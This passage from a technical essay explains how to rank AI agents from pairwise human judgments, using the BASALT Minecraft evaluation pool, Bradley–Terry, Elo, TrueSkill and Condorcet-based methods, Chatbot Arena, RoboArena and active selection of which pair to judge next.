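| voggite (3rd) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
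| Random agent | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp won mainly through its waterfalls and houses, for which its team had written fixed building routines. It was closest to the humans on the waterfall task and furthest from them on the animal pen. The other teams finished close together. Three of the eleven listed teams scored slightly below the baseline, with averages between −0.36 and −0.38, although the retrospective elsewhere reports that eleven teams scored above the baseline.

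The retrospective's text also gives GoUp an overall score of 2.09, which does not match its table. GoUp's four task scores add up to 2.91 and average 0.73. The appendix describes the final score as a sum, while the table shows averages, but 2.09 is neither. The figure is most likely a mistake, and the ranking does not depend on it. The table's averages for the other competitors shown here agree with their task scores.

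GoUp's score of 0.73 in 2022 can't be compared with the 0.67 with which KAIROS won in 2021 to measure a year's progress, because each score is relative to that year's competitors. The 2022 averages also appear to include the humans, whose high scores raised the mean and widened the spread, leaving most programs just below zero. Predicting who would win a match would require the original TrueSkill means, before the division, rather than the normalised scores. The gap of 1.44 between GoUp and the weaker human describes only 2022, since all these programs date from that year.

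### Where one number per agent fails

All three methods place the agents on a single scale. Seventeen agents form 136 pairs, each with its own win rate, but a Bradley–Terry fit has only 16 independent score differences to describe them. It can match those win rates only if, whenever A wins at least half the time against B and B wins at least half the time against C, A's win rate against C is at least as high as the larger of those two rates.

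A cycle, like the one among the tidy, large and well-placed houses, breaks this rule. If each agent in the cycle beats the next 60 percent of the time, the best fit still predicts 50 percent for every pair, and more comparisons would not change that. The BASALT pool is too small to show whether such cycles occurred. It averages five to seven comparisons per pair of agents on each task, and a 3–2 result between equal agents is common.

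Scores can also depend on which other agents are in the pool, even without a cycle. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five votes, which can be read as five judges ranking three agents. Two judges rank A first, B second and C third. The other three rank C first, A second and B third. C therefore beats both A and B by 3–2, while A beats B by 5–0. A has won seven of its ten comparisons and C only six, so Elo ranks A first. Lanctot and colleagues fitted the Elo scores to all the data at once, so the order of results did not affect the ranking. The fit gives A about a 58 percent chance of beating C, although C won three of their five comparisons. Without B, which no judge preferred to A, C would come first.

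Whether this is a fault depends on what the ranking is for. C beats every rival in a direct contest, which makes it a Condorcet winner in voting theory. Someone choosing between A and C should take C, but a person who wants an agent that rarely disappoints might prefer A, because two judges ranked C last and none ranked A last.

### Ranking by the fewest contradictions

Lanctot and colleagues look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgements. In their example, the order C, A, B contradicts four judgements, while A, C, B contradicts five. The exact version, the Kemeny–Young method, always puts a Condorcet winner first if there is one. But checking every possible order quickly becomes impractical, since ten agents have 3.6 million orders and 17 have more than 350 trillion.

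Soft Condorcet Optimization replaces the search with a smooth function that a computer can minimise by adjusting a rating θ for each agent:

loss = Σ N(a, b) / (1 + exp((θa − θb)/τ))

N(a, b) is the number of times judges preferred a to b. Each such preference adds almost 0 to the total if a's rating is well above b's, and almost 1 if it is well below, so the total approximates the number of preferences that contradict the ratings. The constant τ sets how sharply the added amount changes between 0 and 1. Once A is rated well above B, widening the gap further barely reduces the total. In a Bradley–Terry fit, by contrast, A's 5–0 record against B keeps raising A's rating, which is how B affects the comparison between A and C.

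Lanctot and colleagues prove that minimizing the loss gives a Condorcet winner the highest rating allowed. The minimum can be hard to find, because the usual method lowers the loss in small steps and may stop at a point that is lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall. In tests on election and preference data with up to ten alternatives, this method put the Condorcet winner first in at least 94 percent of cases where one existed, but with more than 500 alternatives the figure fell to 56 percent. A solver that is guaranteed to get close to the minimum can take exponentially long, and it often failed numerically with as few as five alternatives.

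Unlike a gap between Bradley–Terry scores, the gap below a Condorcet winner also does not translate into a chance of winning, because the method pushes that agent to the top of the permitted range whether it won its contests narrowly or easily. The ratings are enough for a team that only needs an order, but not for one that wants to know how often its new agent would beat the old one.

The gain in accuracy was small on the largest real dataset in the paper, 31,049 human games of the seven-player board game Diplomacy. On games held back for testing, the new method put an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs of players in the wrong order, compared with 8.34 for Elo. The 8.10 figure somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because it is the lowest test error reached during training, and the error rose again with further training.

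Other voting methods have their own drawbacks. Copeland's method, which ranks agents by how many rivals they beat head to head, did exactly as well as Elo on the Diplomacy games. The Borda count, which essentially adds up wins, takes little compute but can favour agents that appear more often. It also ignores chains of comparisons, so it can't be used to compare A and C through their matches against B. Ranked pairs, a more elaborate Condorcet method, was too slow to run on the 52,958 Diplomacy players.

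None of these methods removes a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, three different rankings contradict the judges equally often, and the choice between them is arbitrary. Publishing the head-to-head results beside the scores at least lets readers see the cycle.

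## Placing a new agent among agents already rated

A laboratory that wants to rank a new agent among the 17 in BEDD only needs enough comparisons between the new agent and some of those 17. The known scores of these anchor agents place the new agent on the existing scale.

### The procedure

1. Run the newcomer on each of the eleven published seeds for each task. This makes 44 attempts and, under the time limits, at most about four and a half hours of play.
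2. Record each attempt in the same format as the stored videos, so that judges cannot tell from the picture quality which player is new.
3. Show each new video beside an anchor agent's stored video from the same seed, and have judges fill in the original form.
4. Discard the answers of careless judges. Milani and colleagues dropped people who, for instance, gave the same answer to every task, and a newcomer's judges should meet the same standard.
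5. Add the new comparisons to the old ones and compute the scores again.

The judges should resemble the earlier ones as closely as possible. In 2022, judges needed at least 10,000 completed jobs on Mechanical Turk, an acceptance rate of 99 percent and a score of 65 percent on the Minecraft quiz. TrueSkill, which the benchmark's rules prescribe, can handle results among more than two players. Milani and colleagues suggest that judges could therefore watch several agents at once, which might cost less.

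At BEDD's average of 359 comparisons per agent and 4.87 dollars per comparison, rating a new agent would cost about 1,750 dollars and take about 32 hours of judging. Rating all 18 agents from scratch with the same number of comparisons per agent would take about 3,230 comparisons (18 × 359 / 2) and cost about 15,700 dollars. These estimates are calculated from BEDD's totals, and no group has reported them as actual costs.

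Adding the new agent costs a ninth as much as evaluating every agent afresh. With *n* old agents the fraction is 2/(*n* + 1), so sharing comparisons saves a larger share of the cost as the pool grows. But the full saving only matters to someone who wants the whole ranking. A developer who only wants to know whether the new agent beats GoUp could buy 100 direct comparisons for 487 dollars. The useful part of the pool for that developer is the recordings of GoUp, which make it unnecessary to get GoUp running again.

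### Keeping the old scores or refitting everything

If the old scores stay fixed, only the newcomer's score is unknown. Suppose anchor A has a Bradley–Terry score of 0 and anchor B a score of 1. The newcomer wins 30 of its 40 comparisons with A and 20 of its 40 with B. The best estimate of its score *s* is the one at which the model predicts the 50 wins it actually had:

40 / (1 + exp(−*s*)) + 40 / (1 + exp(−(*s* − 1))) = 50

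The solution is about 1.04, slightly above B.

A refit re-estimates all three scores. Taken alone, the newcomer's results put it 1.10 above A and level with B, which suggests that B is 1.10 above A rather than 1. The refit would therefore widen the gap between A and B a little, by an amount that depends on how many comparisons produced the old estimate.

Keeping the old agents' scores fixed when a new agent is added keeps the published leaderboard stable, but any error in those scores can carry over into the new agent's score. Refitting all the scores together uses all the evidence, but it can make two old agents swap places even though nobody has compared them again, which is awkward for anyone who has quoted the old ranking. Refitting is still better in most cases, as long as each version of the ranking is dated.

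TrueSkill allows an intermediate approach, in which a group starts the anchors at their final means and uncertainties and the newcomer at the usual starting values. The new results then mostly change the newcomer's rating. The outcome depends slightly on the order of the answers, so a group that has the whole file of comparisons has little reason to settle for this approach.

The scores on the 2022 leaderboard cannot serve as fixed anchors, because the organisers normalised them using the mean and spread of all the agents on each task. If 17 house scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, adding a newcomer at 2.4 and normalising again would lower GoUp's score from 1.11 to about 0.87, even though its houses have not changed. Anyone adding an agent should recompute the original ratings from the stored comparisons.

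### How precise the new score is

Write *p* for the newcomer's chance of beating a given anchor, and let *y* be 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The log-likelihood of one decisive comparison is

*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

Its slope with respect to the newcomer's score is *y* − *p*. As the score rises, *p* rises too, and the slope falls at the rate *p*(1 − *p*). The faster it falls, the more sharply the likelihood peaks at the best score, so statisticians call *p*(1 − *p*) the information in the comparison. Information from independent comparisons adds up. With enough of them, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the estimated score, is roughly

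standard error = 1 / √(Σ *p*(1 − *p*))

A hundred comparisons with evenly matched anchors carry 100 × 0.25 = 25 units of information, so the standard error is 0.2, or about 35 Elo points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.4 either way. A hundred comparisons are therefore only just enough to distinguish an agent that equals its opponents from one with a lead of 0.4, which wins 60 percent of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many comparisons.

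Lopsided matches teach much less:

| Newcomer's chance of winning | Information per comparison | Standard error after 100 | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.23 | 133 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.33 | 278 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.46 | 526 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.01 | 2,525 |

A comparison with an opponent that the newcomer beats 95 percent of the time gives about a fifth as much information as an even match. The random agent is therefore a poor anchor for a competent newcomer, though it is useful for checking the judges.

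The real error will be larger than the formula gives, partly because of draws. In the village tasks, judges judged 44 percent of comparisons to be draws, so getting 100 decisive results there would take about 179 comparisons and cost 870 dollars.

The comparisons are also not independent. At BEDD's density, a newcomer would get about 90 comparisons per task from eleven recordings, so judges would watch each recording about eight times. If the agent fell into a ravine at the start of one recording, that accident would affect all eight comparisons. More judges would reduce the disagreement about those eleven attempts, but they would not show how the agent does in a twelfth world. Recording the newcomer on more seeds wouldn't help unless the old agents had recordings on those seeds too.

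The anchors' own scores are also uncertain. BEDD's agents have roughly 50 to 60 decisive comparisons per task, which gives a standard error of about 0.27 at best, if all those matches were close. When the old scores stay fixed, the newcomer's score includes an average of the anchors' errors, weighted by how much information each anchor's matches with the newcomer provide. If all 100 matches are with one such anchor, the total standard error is √(0.2² + 0.27²), or 0.34, but spreading them evenly over ten anchors with independent errors reduces it to 0.22.

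In practice the anchors' errors are partly shared, because each old comparison helped to set two scores, but a refit can account for this. Fang and colleagues describe an analysis that treats the information about all the scores as a weighted network of agents. A new agent with strong links to many well-connected agents gets a precise score, while one that has been compared only with a poorly measured anchor cannot be placed more precisely than that anchor.

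### When the newcomer beats every anchor

If the new agent wins all 30 of its comparisons with the best anchor, its Bradley–Terry score has no upper limit, as with any unbeaten agent. The standard error formula is then no longer useful.

The results do set a lower limit on the newcomer's rating. An agent with a 90 percent chance of winning each match would win 30 in a row only about 4 percent of the time. The newcomer's chance is therefore probably above 90 percent, which puts its rating at least 2.2 above the anchor's.

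The usual way to get the single number a leaderboard needs is to penalise extreme scores, but the result depends heavily on how strong the penalty is. One way to apply the penalty is to add imaginary results. Adding half a win and half a loss to the 30 wins puts the newcomer 4.1 above the anchor, while adding a whole win and a whole loss puts it 3.4 above. The judges' answers give no reason to prefer either figure, so a leaderboard should print "at least 2.2" beside whichever it uses.

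The real remedy is a stronger anchor. BEDD's strongest anchors are its two human experts. If a program beat them every time, measuring its lead would require comparisons with better human players or another program of similar strength. The same problem arises for an agent that loses to everything.

### When no anchor is close

A new agent can also fall into a gap between those already rated. BEDD has no average scores between GoUp's 0.73 and the weaker human expert's 2.17. Any program that improves substantially on GoUp without matching people will land in this gap, and the next generation of agents probably will too.

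The averages hide large differences between tasks. The gap between the best of the five leading teams and the weaker human is only 0.73 on the waterfall task, but 2.18 on the animal pen. These normalised scores don't translate directly into win rates, so the following example is only illustrative. If a newcomer beat GoUp 95 percent of the time and lost to the humans 95 percent of the time, it would need 526 decisive comparisons for a standard error of 0.2. That would cost about 2,600 dollars for a single task, compared with 487 dollars if the anchors were evenly matched with the newcomer.

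Someone could fill the gap with new anchors. Beginners could play the eleven test worlds, or experts could play them with less time. The laboratory could also enter an earlier, weaker version of its own agent. BEDD's thousands of demonstration videos probably can't supply ordinary players for this purpose, because the organisers kept the test seeds for evaluation, so the videos should show other worlds. Each intermediate player needs comparisons with the agents both above and below it. If the group publishes the recordings and the answers, every later newcomer can use them without repeating the work.

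### When the judges have changed

Judges in 2026 may differ from BEDD's 2022 judges in what they consider a good house or in how attentive they are.

Some evidence on this comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare the answers of two anonymous language models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters could choose either answer, a tie or "both are bad". They became harder to please, and the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But they still preferred the same models in 2024, when they cast most of the votes, and the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend that year.

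This is encouraging for a pool of comparisons, because the verdicts are relative. But sixteen months of chat votes are only weak evidence about Minecraft videos judged almost four years apart. The BASALT form also has no "both are bad" button, so more demanding judges might click "draw" when both houses disappoint them. Hiring the 2022 judges again wouldn't solve the problem, because Chen and colleagues found that individual voters also became harsher over time.

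A group can check for such changes by asking today's judges to compare some of the old pairs again, using the same recordings. Suppose one agent beat another in 80 percent of decisive comparisons in 2022, a lead of 1.39 on the Bradley–Terry scale, but wins only 70 percent with today's judges, a lead of 0.85. If the leads in other repeated pairs have shrunk by the same factor, 0.61, today's judges are probably just noisier. A newcomer that leads an anchor by 0.85 today would then lead it by 1.39 on the old scale.

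A hundred repeated comparisons would cost another $487. If they were all of a single pair, the standard error of its win rate would still be nearly five percentage points, so it makes sense to repeat several pairs that cover the whole range of scores. The repeats can probably go into the same sessions as the new agent's matches, because Chen and colleagues found that voters were no harsher just after seeing a strong model.

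They also tested a correction of this kind on the "both are bad" votes. For each model they examined, they estimated each month's change in harshness from other models' pairs and subtracted it from that model's pairs. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The correction worked because the change was much the same for all models. If today's BASALT judges preferred tidy houses where the old ones preferred large houses, some agents would gain and others would lose, and no single factor could link the two scales. The group would then have to compare the anchors with one another again and fit the scores to the new answers alone. It could still use the stored recordings instead of rerunning the old agents, but it could no longer use the 2022 verdicts for this ranking.

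### Has anyone used BEDD this way?

Milani and colleagues offered the pool as a preliminary leaderboard for new algorithms. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published study in which people compared a later agent with the pool's stored recordings. There also seem to be no human-judged results on the four tasks for agents from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how much the gap between programs and people has narrowed.

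The closest work is a follow-up by UniTeam, which came second in 2022. Its agent searches recorded human play for the moment most similar to what it sees, then copies the player's actions until the two situations diverge. Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) reported in *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* that the agent found a cave in 40 percent of attempts. Malato, Leopold and colleagues (2024) reported 43 percent in *Zero-Shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset*, compared with 24 to 33 percent for three agents that learned by imitation from the same 100 demonstrations.

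For both papers, the researchers measured success with a small network they had trained to recognise caves, rather than with new human comparisons. An attempt succeeded if the network detected a cave for more than five seconds without interruption. They removed the agents' ability to end an attempt, so the test did not measure whether an agent can recognise when it has finished, which the BASALT judges had to consider. For the 2024 paper, they also used 20 seeds hand-picked to make sure there were caves, explaining that the official seeds were not public. BEDD had published its eleven seeds per task only a month earlier.

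These success rates can't be converted to BEDD's scale. UniTeam's competition entry has both a success rate and a BEDD cave score (0.56), but one agent isn't enough to work out the conversion.

Working like this saves a team money. For the 2024 paper, the researchers tried nine values for each of two settings, with 30 attempts per value. Judging those 18 variants with 100 human comparisons each would have cost about $8,800 at BEDD's price, while the network could judge them for almost nothing. Old software is another obstacle to using the pool. The $14,000 saving from a shared pool is therefore still an estimate, which nobody seems to have tested.

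### Pools that keep growing

A fixed set of comparisons goes out of date quickly when the agents being compared change. Jung and colleagues collected 4,075 expert votes on ten website tools, but every website in the study dates from three days in August 2025, and they acknowledge that later releases have no score. Other projects keep collecting comparisons so that new agents can be added at any time.

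Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, began collecting votes in April 2023. A visitor types any request, reads two models' answers and votes before learning which models wrote them. By January 2024, the site had collected around 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, covering more than 50 models (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). The total had passed 3 million by April 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

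In the 2024 version, the operators simply added a new model to the set from which the site drew pairs. The site showed close pairs more often, and the operators fitted Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes together. They weighted each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing its pair, so that frequently shown pairs did not dominate the scores.

The average model had about 8,000 votes. If none were ties and every vote compared evenly matched models, the standard error would be about 0.02, or 4 Elo points, which is nearly ten times as precise as a hundred comparisons would give. A site needs roughly this precision to rank dozens of similar models. At the 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day that Chiang and colleagues reported, a new model would need four to eight days to collect 8,000 votes, even if it appeared in every match.

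The ranking method favoured newcomers. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lay above its own. A new model with few votes had a wide interval, so few others lay entirely above it, and the model could start near the top and drop as votes arrived. Xbox Live's rule subtracted three times the uncertainty from each player's mean skill estimate, which put newcomers at a disadvantage.

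*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to robots, where each comparison takes far more work. Its evaluations take place at seven universities that all own the same kind of robot arm. An evaluator arranges some objects, writes an instruction such as putting one object into another, and runs two policies in turn from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which policies they are. The evaluator then records which did better, explains why, and gives each a progress score from 0 to 100.

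A bad new policy could break the robot, so admission is stricter than in Chatbot Arena. The developer runs the policy on their own server, and the organisers check that its inputs and outputs have the right format. A specially trained evaluator then tries it on a few tasks, ready to step in if the arm does something dangerous. The policy joins the pool only after these checks. Each comparison that developers run for others earns them a credit for one comparison of their own policy. Several institutions donate evaluations to researchers who have no robot.

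Atreya and colleagues collected 612 comparisons of seven policies, or about 175 per policy. To check the ranking, they also had the evaluators run the other five policies on every task, for 4,284 runs in all, and ranked the policies by average progress. Random subsets of about 100 comparisons gave a ranking close to this one. A subset of that size has only about 29 comparisons per policy, which gives a standard error of nearly 0.4 even if all the matches were close, so it can separate policies that differ a lot but not near equals. The experiment ranked all seven policies together and did not test how many comparisons an eighth would need.

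Evaluators choose their own tasks, so a policy's results depend partly on what they ask it to do. Atreya and colleagues therefore extended the Bradley–Terry model. Writing L(*x*) for 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)), their formula is

P(A beats B) = Σ νₜ × L(θA + ψAₜ − τₜ) × (1 − L(θB + ψBₜ − τₜ))

The sum runs over several hidden types of task. For each type *t*, νₜ is how common it is, τₜ is how hard it is, and ψAₜ is how much better or worse A does on it than expected from its overall score θA. Roughly, A wins when it can do the task and B cannot. The model infers the types from the preferences alone, and the resulting ranking was closer to the full one than those from Elo or the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The drawback is that the model must also estimate a new agent's ψ for every type of task, and a handful of comparisons is too few to do this well.

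| | BEDD | Chatbot Arena (January 2024) | RoboArena (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test conditions | Eleven fixed worlds per task | Whatever the visitor types | Whatever scene and task the evaluator sets up |
| Old competitors | Stored recordings | Running models | Running policies |
| Checks on a newcomer | None after the competition | The operators add the model | Format check and supervised trial |
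| Who judges | Judges whom the developer pays | Visitors, for free | Evaluators, in exchange for credits |
| Comparisons per competitor | About 359, or 90 per task | About 8,000 | About 175 |
| Standard error if all were decisive and even | 0.21 per task | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The two open pools need their old competitors to keep running, because a newcomer is tested on new requests or scenes. Versions must also stay fixed, because a company that updates a model under the same name has in effect entered a new competitor, which the old votes no longer describe. About 70 percent of the Chatbot Arena votes from the period that Chen and colleagues studied were between two models with fixed versions. When a developer shuts a model down, its past votes still help to link the scores of the models it was compared with, but no newcomer can be compared with it directly. BEDD avoids this problem by using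 stored recordings.

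## Choosing which pair to judge next

If a website picks pairs at random, judges will often watch contests whose result anyone could have predicted, such as a human expert's house against the random agent's. These lopsided matches teach very little. Active pair selection avoids much of this waste by using the answers so far to decide which pair to show next. It works as a loop:

1. Estimate each agent's latent score, and how uncertain that score is, from the answers so far.
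2. Give every possible pair a number for how much its answer should improve the ranking. With BEDD's 136 pairs, this takes a computer almost no time.
3. Show a judge the pair with the highest number, or draw a pair at random with better pairs more likely to come up.
4. Add the answer and update the scores.
5. Stop when the ranking is good enough or the money runs out.

The loop has no judgments to base its choices on at first, so it usually starts with a fixed set of pairs. In *RAVEN-Eval*, Jia, Qian and colleagues (2026) had five experts compare videos from up to 20 AI video generators. For each task, the experts first judged four rounds of pairs chosen so that every generator got some comparisons, and then a selection rule chose the later pairs.

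### How the rules score a pair

In their plan for the 2021 BASALT competition, Shah and colleagues proposed to select the matches with the largest expected gain in information. They gave no formula, but with TrueSkill a natural version is to pick the pair whose answer should most reduce the two agents' uncertainty. In the TrueSkill update, a decisive result lowers each agent's variance σ² by *w*σ⁴/*c*², where *w* depends on who wins. Averaging over the two possible results gives

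expected reduction = (σA⁴ + σB⁴) / *c*² × φ(*t*)² / (*p*(1 − *p*))

where *p* = Φ(*t*) is A's chance of winning. The last factor is 0.64 for an even match and shrinks as the match becomes lopsided. The fourth powers favour uncertain agents very strongly, so a newcomer will get most of the judges' attention until its score settles down.

Jia and colleagues used a simpler sum, which also rewards uncertainty and closeness:

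score = 1.2 × (σA + σB) + exp(−|μA − μB| / 4.17) + 0.6 × *C* − 0.8 × *R*

*C* is a bonus for generators with few comparisons so far, and *R* is a penalty for showing the same generator twice in a row. The rule never shows an expert the same pair twice. The constant 4.17 looks too large for its purpose. It equals TrueSkill's β on Xbox Live, but Jia and colleagues started each generator with an uncertainty of 0.83, a tenth of the Xbox value. A gap of 2 between two means, more than twice that starting uncertainty, still leaves the closeness term at 0.62 out of 1. The rule therefore selects generators mostly for their uncertainty and much less for how close they are.

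Chatbot Arena's 2024 rule looked at pairs instead of individual models. Chiang and colleagues drew each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would shrink the confidence interval for that pair's result. If the votes on a pair have standard deviation *d* and the pair already has *n* of them, the gain is roughly

*d*/√*n* − *d*/√(*n* + 1)

An evenly matched pair has the largest *d*, and the gain falls quickly as the pair receives more votes. A pair with 10 votes is over 900 times as likely to be chosen as an equally close pair with 1,000.

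Entropy rules choose the pair whose result is hardest to predict. If *p* is the predicted probability that one agent wins, the entropy of the result is −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.5 and zero when the winner is certain. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) replaces entropy with the simpler *p*(1 − *p*), which has the same peak. Neither formula distinguishes between agents whose scores are still uncertain and agents known to be equally good, on which judges will keep splitting evenly. More comparisons help only in the first case.

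A knowledge-gradient rule asks directly how much better the ranking would be after one more answer. If *V* is some measure of the ranking's quality, the value of comparing A and B is

*p* × *V*(if A wins) + (1 − *p*) × *V*(if B wins) − *V*(now)

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) presents three such rules, developed for marking pupils' essays by comparison. The first picks the pair whose result is likely to change the order most. The second picks the pair whose result should leave the least uncertainty about each essay's rank, and the third picks the pair whose result should spread the scores furthest apart relative to their uncertainty. Refitting the model for both possible results of all 136 BEDD pairs would take 272 fits before every question. Jayasinghe and colleagues avoid refitting by approximating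 each fit with a quick update of the means and uncertainties.

### One choice worked by hand

Suppose a pool uses the scale of Jia and colleagues, on which new agents start with a mean (μ) of 5 and an uncertainty (σ) of 0.83. Agents A and B both have a mean of 5.5, and their uncertainty has fallen to 0.3 because judges have compared them many times. A weak agent, D, has a mean of 3.0 and an uncertainty of 0.4. A newcomer, N, has had only a couple of comparisons and has a mean of 5.0 and an uncertainty of 0.8. The next judge could see A against B, N against A, or N against D.

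Take N against A. Setting β to half the starting uncertainty, as on Xbox Live, gives *c*² = 2 × 0.417² + 0.8² + 0.3² = 1.08, so *t* = (5.0 − 5.5)/1.04 = −0.48 and N has a 32 percent chance of winning. The expected reduction in variance is (0.410 + 0.008)/1.08 × 0.126/0.216, or about 0.23. The sum used by Jia and colleagues, leaving out the bonus and the penalty, is 1.2 × 1.1 + exp(−0.5/4.17) = 2.21. The same steps for the other two pairs give this table:

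| Pair | First agent's chance of winning | *p*(1 − *p*) | Sum of uncertainty and closeness | Expected reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50% | **0.25** | 1.72 | 0.02 |
| N against A | 32% | 0.22 | **2.21** | **0.23** |
| N against D | 97% | 0.03 | 2.06 | 0.06 |

The *p*(1 − *p*) rule picks A against B, although their scores are already well known and another judgment would add almost no information. N against A is the better choice because its expected reduction in variance is more than ten times as large. The sum is also highest for N against A, but only by a small margin. If D's uncertainty were 0.6 instead of 0.4, N against D would have the highest sum, at 2.30, and the judge would watch a match that N is almost certain to win.

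### Looking only for the best agent

Some developers don't need a full ranking. A team with twenty versions of its own agent may only want to know which one to release. This is close to what computer scientists call a bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit" slot machines. A player faces several machines with unknown payouts and must divide the coins between testing machines and playing the one that looks best. In a dueling bandit problem, the player tries two machines at a time and learns only which did better, just as a judge reports only which of two agents did better.

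A well-known bandit method, Upper Confidence Bounds, gives each agent its average score plus a bonus for being little tested:

average score + *C* × √(log(2*T*) / *T*ₐ)

*T* is the number of rounds so far, *T*ₐ is the number of times the method has tested agent *a*, and the constant *C* sets how much to explore. The method then tests the agents with the highest totals. An agent that does badly soon gets few further tests, which saves a lot of judging but leaves the bottom of the ranking very imprecise. On BEDD, a search for the best competitor would quickly start using nearly all its comparisons on the two human experts, so it wouldn't show whether UniTeam is better than voggite.

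Some dueling bandit algorithms estimate a full ranking. KemenyEl, for example, looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons. These algorithms must also keep comparing agents in the middle and at the bottom, so they save far fewer comparisons than algorithms that focus on the top agents.

### What the tests found

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly 17 methods approach the correct ranking as data arrive. In each round, a method gets the scores of two agents on one task and reports a new ranking. The error for all eight agents is the share of the 28 pairs that the ranking puts in the wrong order. The error for the top three also counts how many of the three best agents the method failed to identify. The paper averages both errors over 10,000 rounds, so a method does well only if it becomes accurate early.

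The first experiments used artificial data for eight agents and 50 tasks, with a known true ranking. In one version, the agents ranked nearly the same on most tasks, and in another their ranking varied more from task to task. The next experiments used published results for eight agents, including a human and a random player, on 57 Atari games, with each score drawn from a bell curve with the published mean and spread.

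| Method | How it chooses agents | Artificial data, similar tasks (top 3) | Artificial data, varied tasks (top 3) | Atari (top 3) | Atari (all 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | At random | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Elo, fitted to all results | At random | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| Proportional representation | At random, but selects tasks | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
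| Average score | At random | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 | 0.260 |
| Upper Confidence Bounds | Actively | 0.003 | 0.046 | 0.242 | 0.074 |
| Maximal lotteries, fitted to all results | Actively | 0.019 | 0.079 | 0.043 | 0.022 |

Elo was never the best method in this table, but it did reasonably well everywhere, and Lanctot and colleagues call it a consistently reliable choice. Averaging scores worked very well on the artificial data and terribly on Atari. Soft Condorcet Optimization, which looks for the ranking with the fewest contradictions, did best on Atari. Lanctot and colleagues describe its lead over Elo as two-fold, but in their figures Elo's error was about 1.7 times as large for the top three agents and 1.35 times as large for all eight. On average, Elo put about 0.3 pairs out of 28 in the wrong order, and Soft Condorcet Optimization about 0.2.

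The Atari test may also have favoured Soft Condorcet Optimization. Nobody knows the true ranking of the Atari agents, so Lanctot and colleagues used in its place the order that disagrees least with the rankings from the 57 games, which is almost the same order that Soft Condorcet Optimization tries to find.

A more basic limit is that the experiment mostly compares ways of turning results into a ranking, rather than ways of choosing pairs for human judges. Twelve of the 17 methods picked their agents at random, including every version of Elo and Soft Condorcet Optimization. The four methods that chose agents actively on Atari all did worse than Elo with random pairs, but they also calculated their rankings differently, so this doesn't show that active choice caused the worse results. The data are also game scores rather than human judgments, so they don't include draws where a judge saw nothing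 to prefer in either agent, or answers from judges who skipped through the video.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos tested pair selection more directly, in a simulation of the human feedback used to train AI systems. They gave 100 items true values from a bell curve and used a formula to simulate the judgments, including ties, which were most common between similar items. Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, starts with random pairs and then works in rounds like a chess tournament, matching items by the *p*(1 − *p*) rule. For most numbers of comparisons, it ranked the items better than a Bradley–Terry fit to random pairs, which needed more than 17,500 comparisons to overtake it.

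The number of comparisons Swiss InfoGain itself used is less clear. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos report around 550 in one experiment but an average of just under 2,500 in another. Their claim of 86 percent greater data efficiency than random pairs corresponds to the higher figure. The simulated judges also behaved exactly as the formula assumed, which real judges will not do.

Sato (2025), in *Interestingness First Classifiers*, found almost no gain from an active ranking method over simply counting wins. A language model compared columns of a dataset, such as the humidity and the carbon dioxide level in an office, and chose which would be the more interesting predictor of whether someone was there. Sato tested both methods with budgets of 8 to 256 comparisons, using the results of 4,096 comparisons as the reference. The active method was very conservative and left many pairs unresolved. It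 also needed each answer before it could choose the next question, while counting wins allowed many questions to be asked at once.

But the two datasets had only five and seven columns. Five columns form ten pairs, so 256 comparisons are enough to judge every pair about 25 times, which leaves little to gain from choosing pairs carefully.

### When selection is worth the trouble

Showing only evenly matched pairs saves more comparisons when the agents' scores are more spread out. Suppose their Bradley–Terry scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A random pair then gives on average about 73 percent as much information as an even match, so showing only even matches would save roughly a quarter of the comparisons. With a standard deviation of 3, a random pair gives only about 35 percent as much, and the saving rises to nearly two thirds. If all the agents are about equally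 good, every pair is already an even match, and choosing close pairs saves nothing.

At BEDD's price, a quarter of the 359 comparisons for an average agent costs about $440. A team adding one agent may reasonably decide that saving that much doesn't justify writing and checking a selection rule. The rule is much easier to justify for a competition with dozens of entries.

Choosing pairs carefully also helps most when there are many agents and few judgements for each. A new agent can first be compared with one in the middle of the ranking, then with a stronger one if it wins or a weaker one if it loses. After a handful of comparisons, it will mostly be compared with agents about as good as it is. Once every pair has been compared dozens of times, the order of the easy pairs is settled however they were chosen, and only the close pairs need more comparisons.

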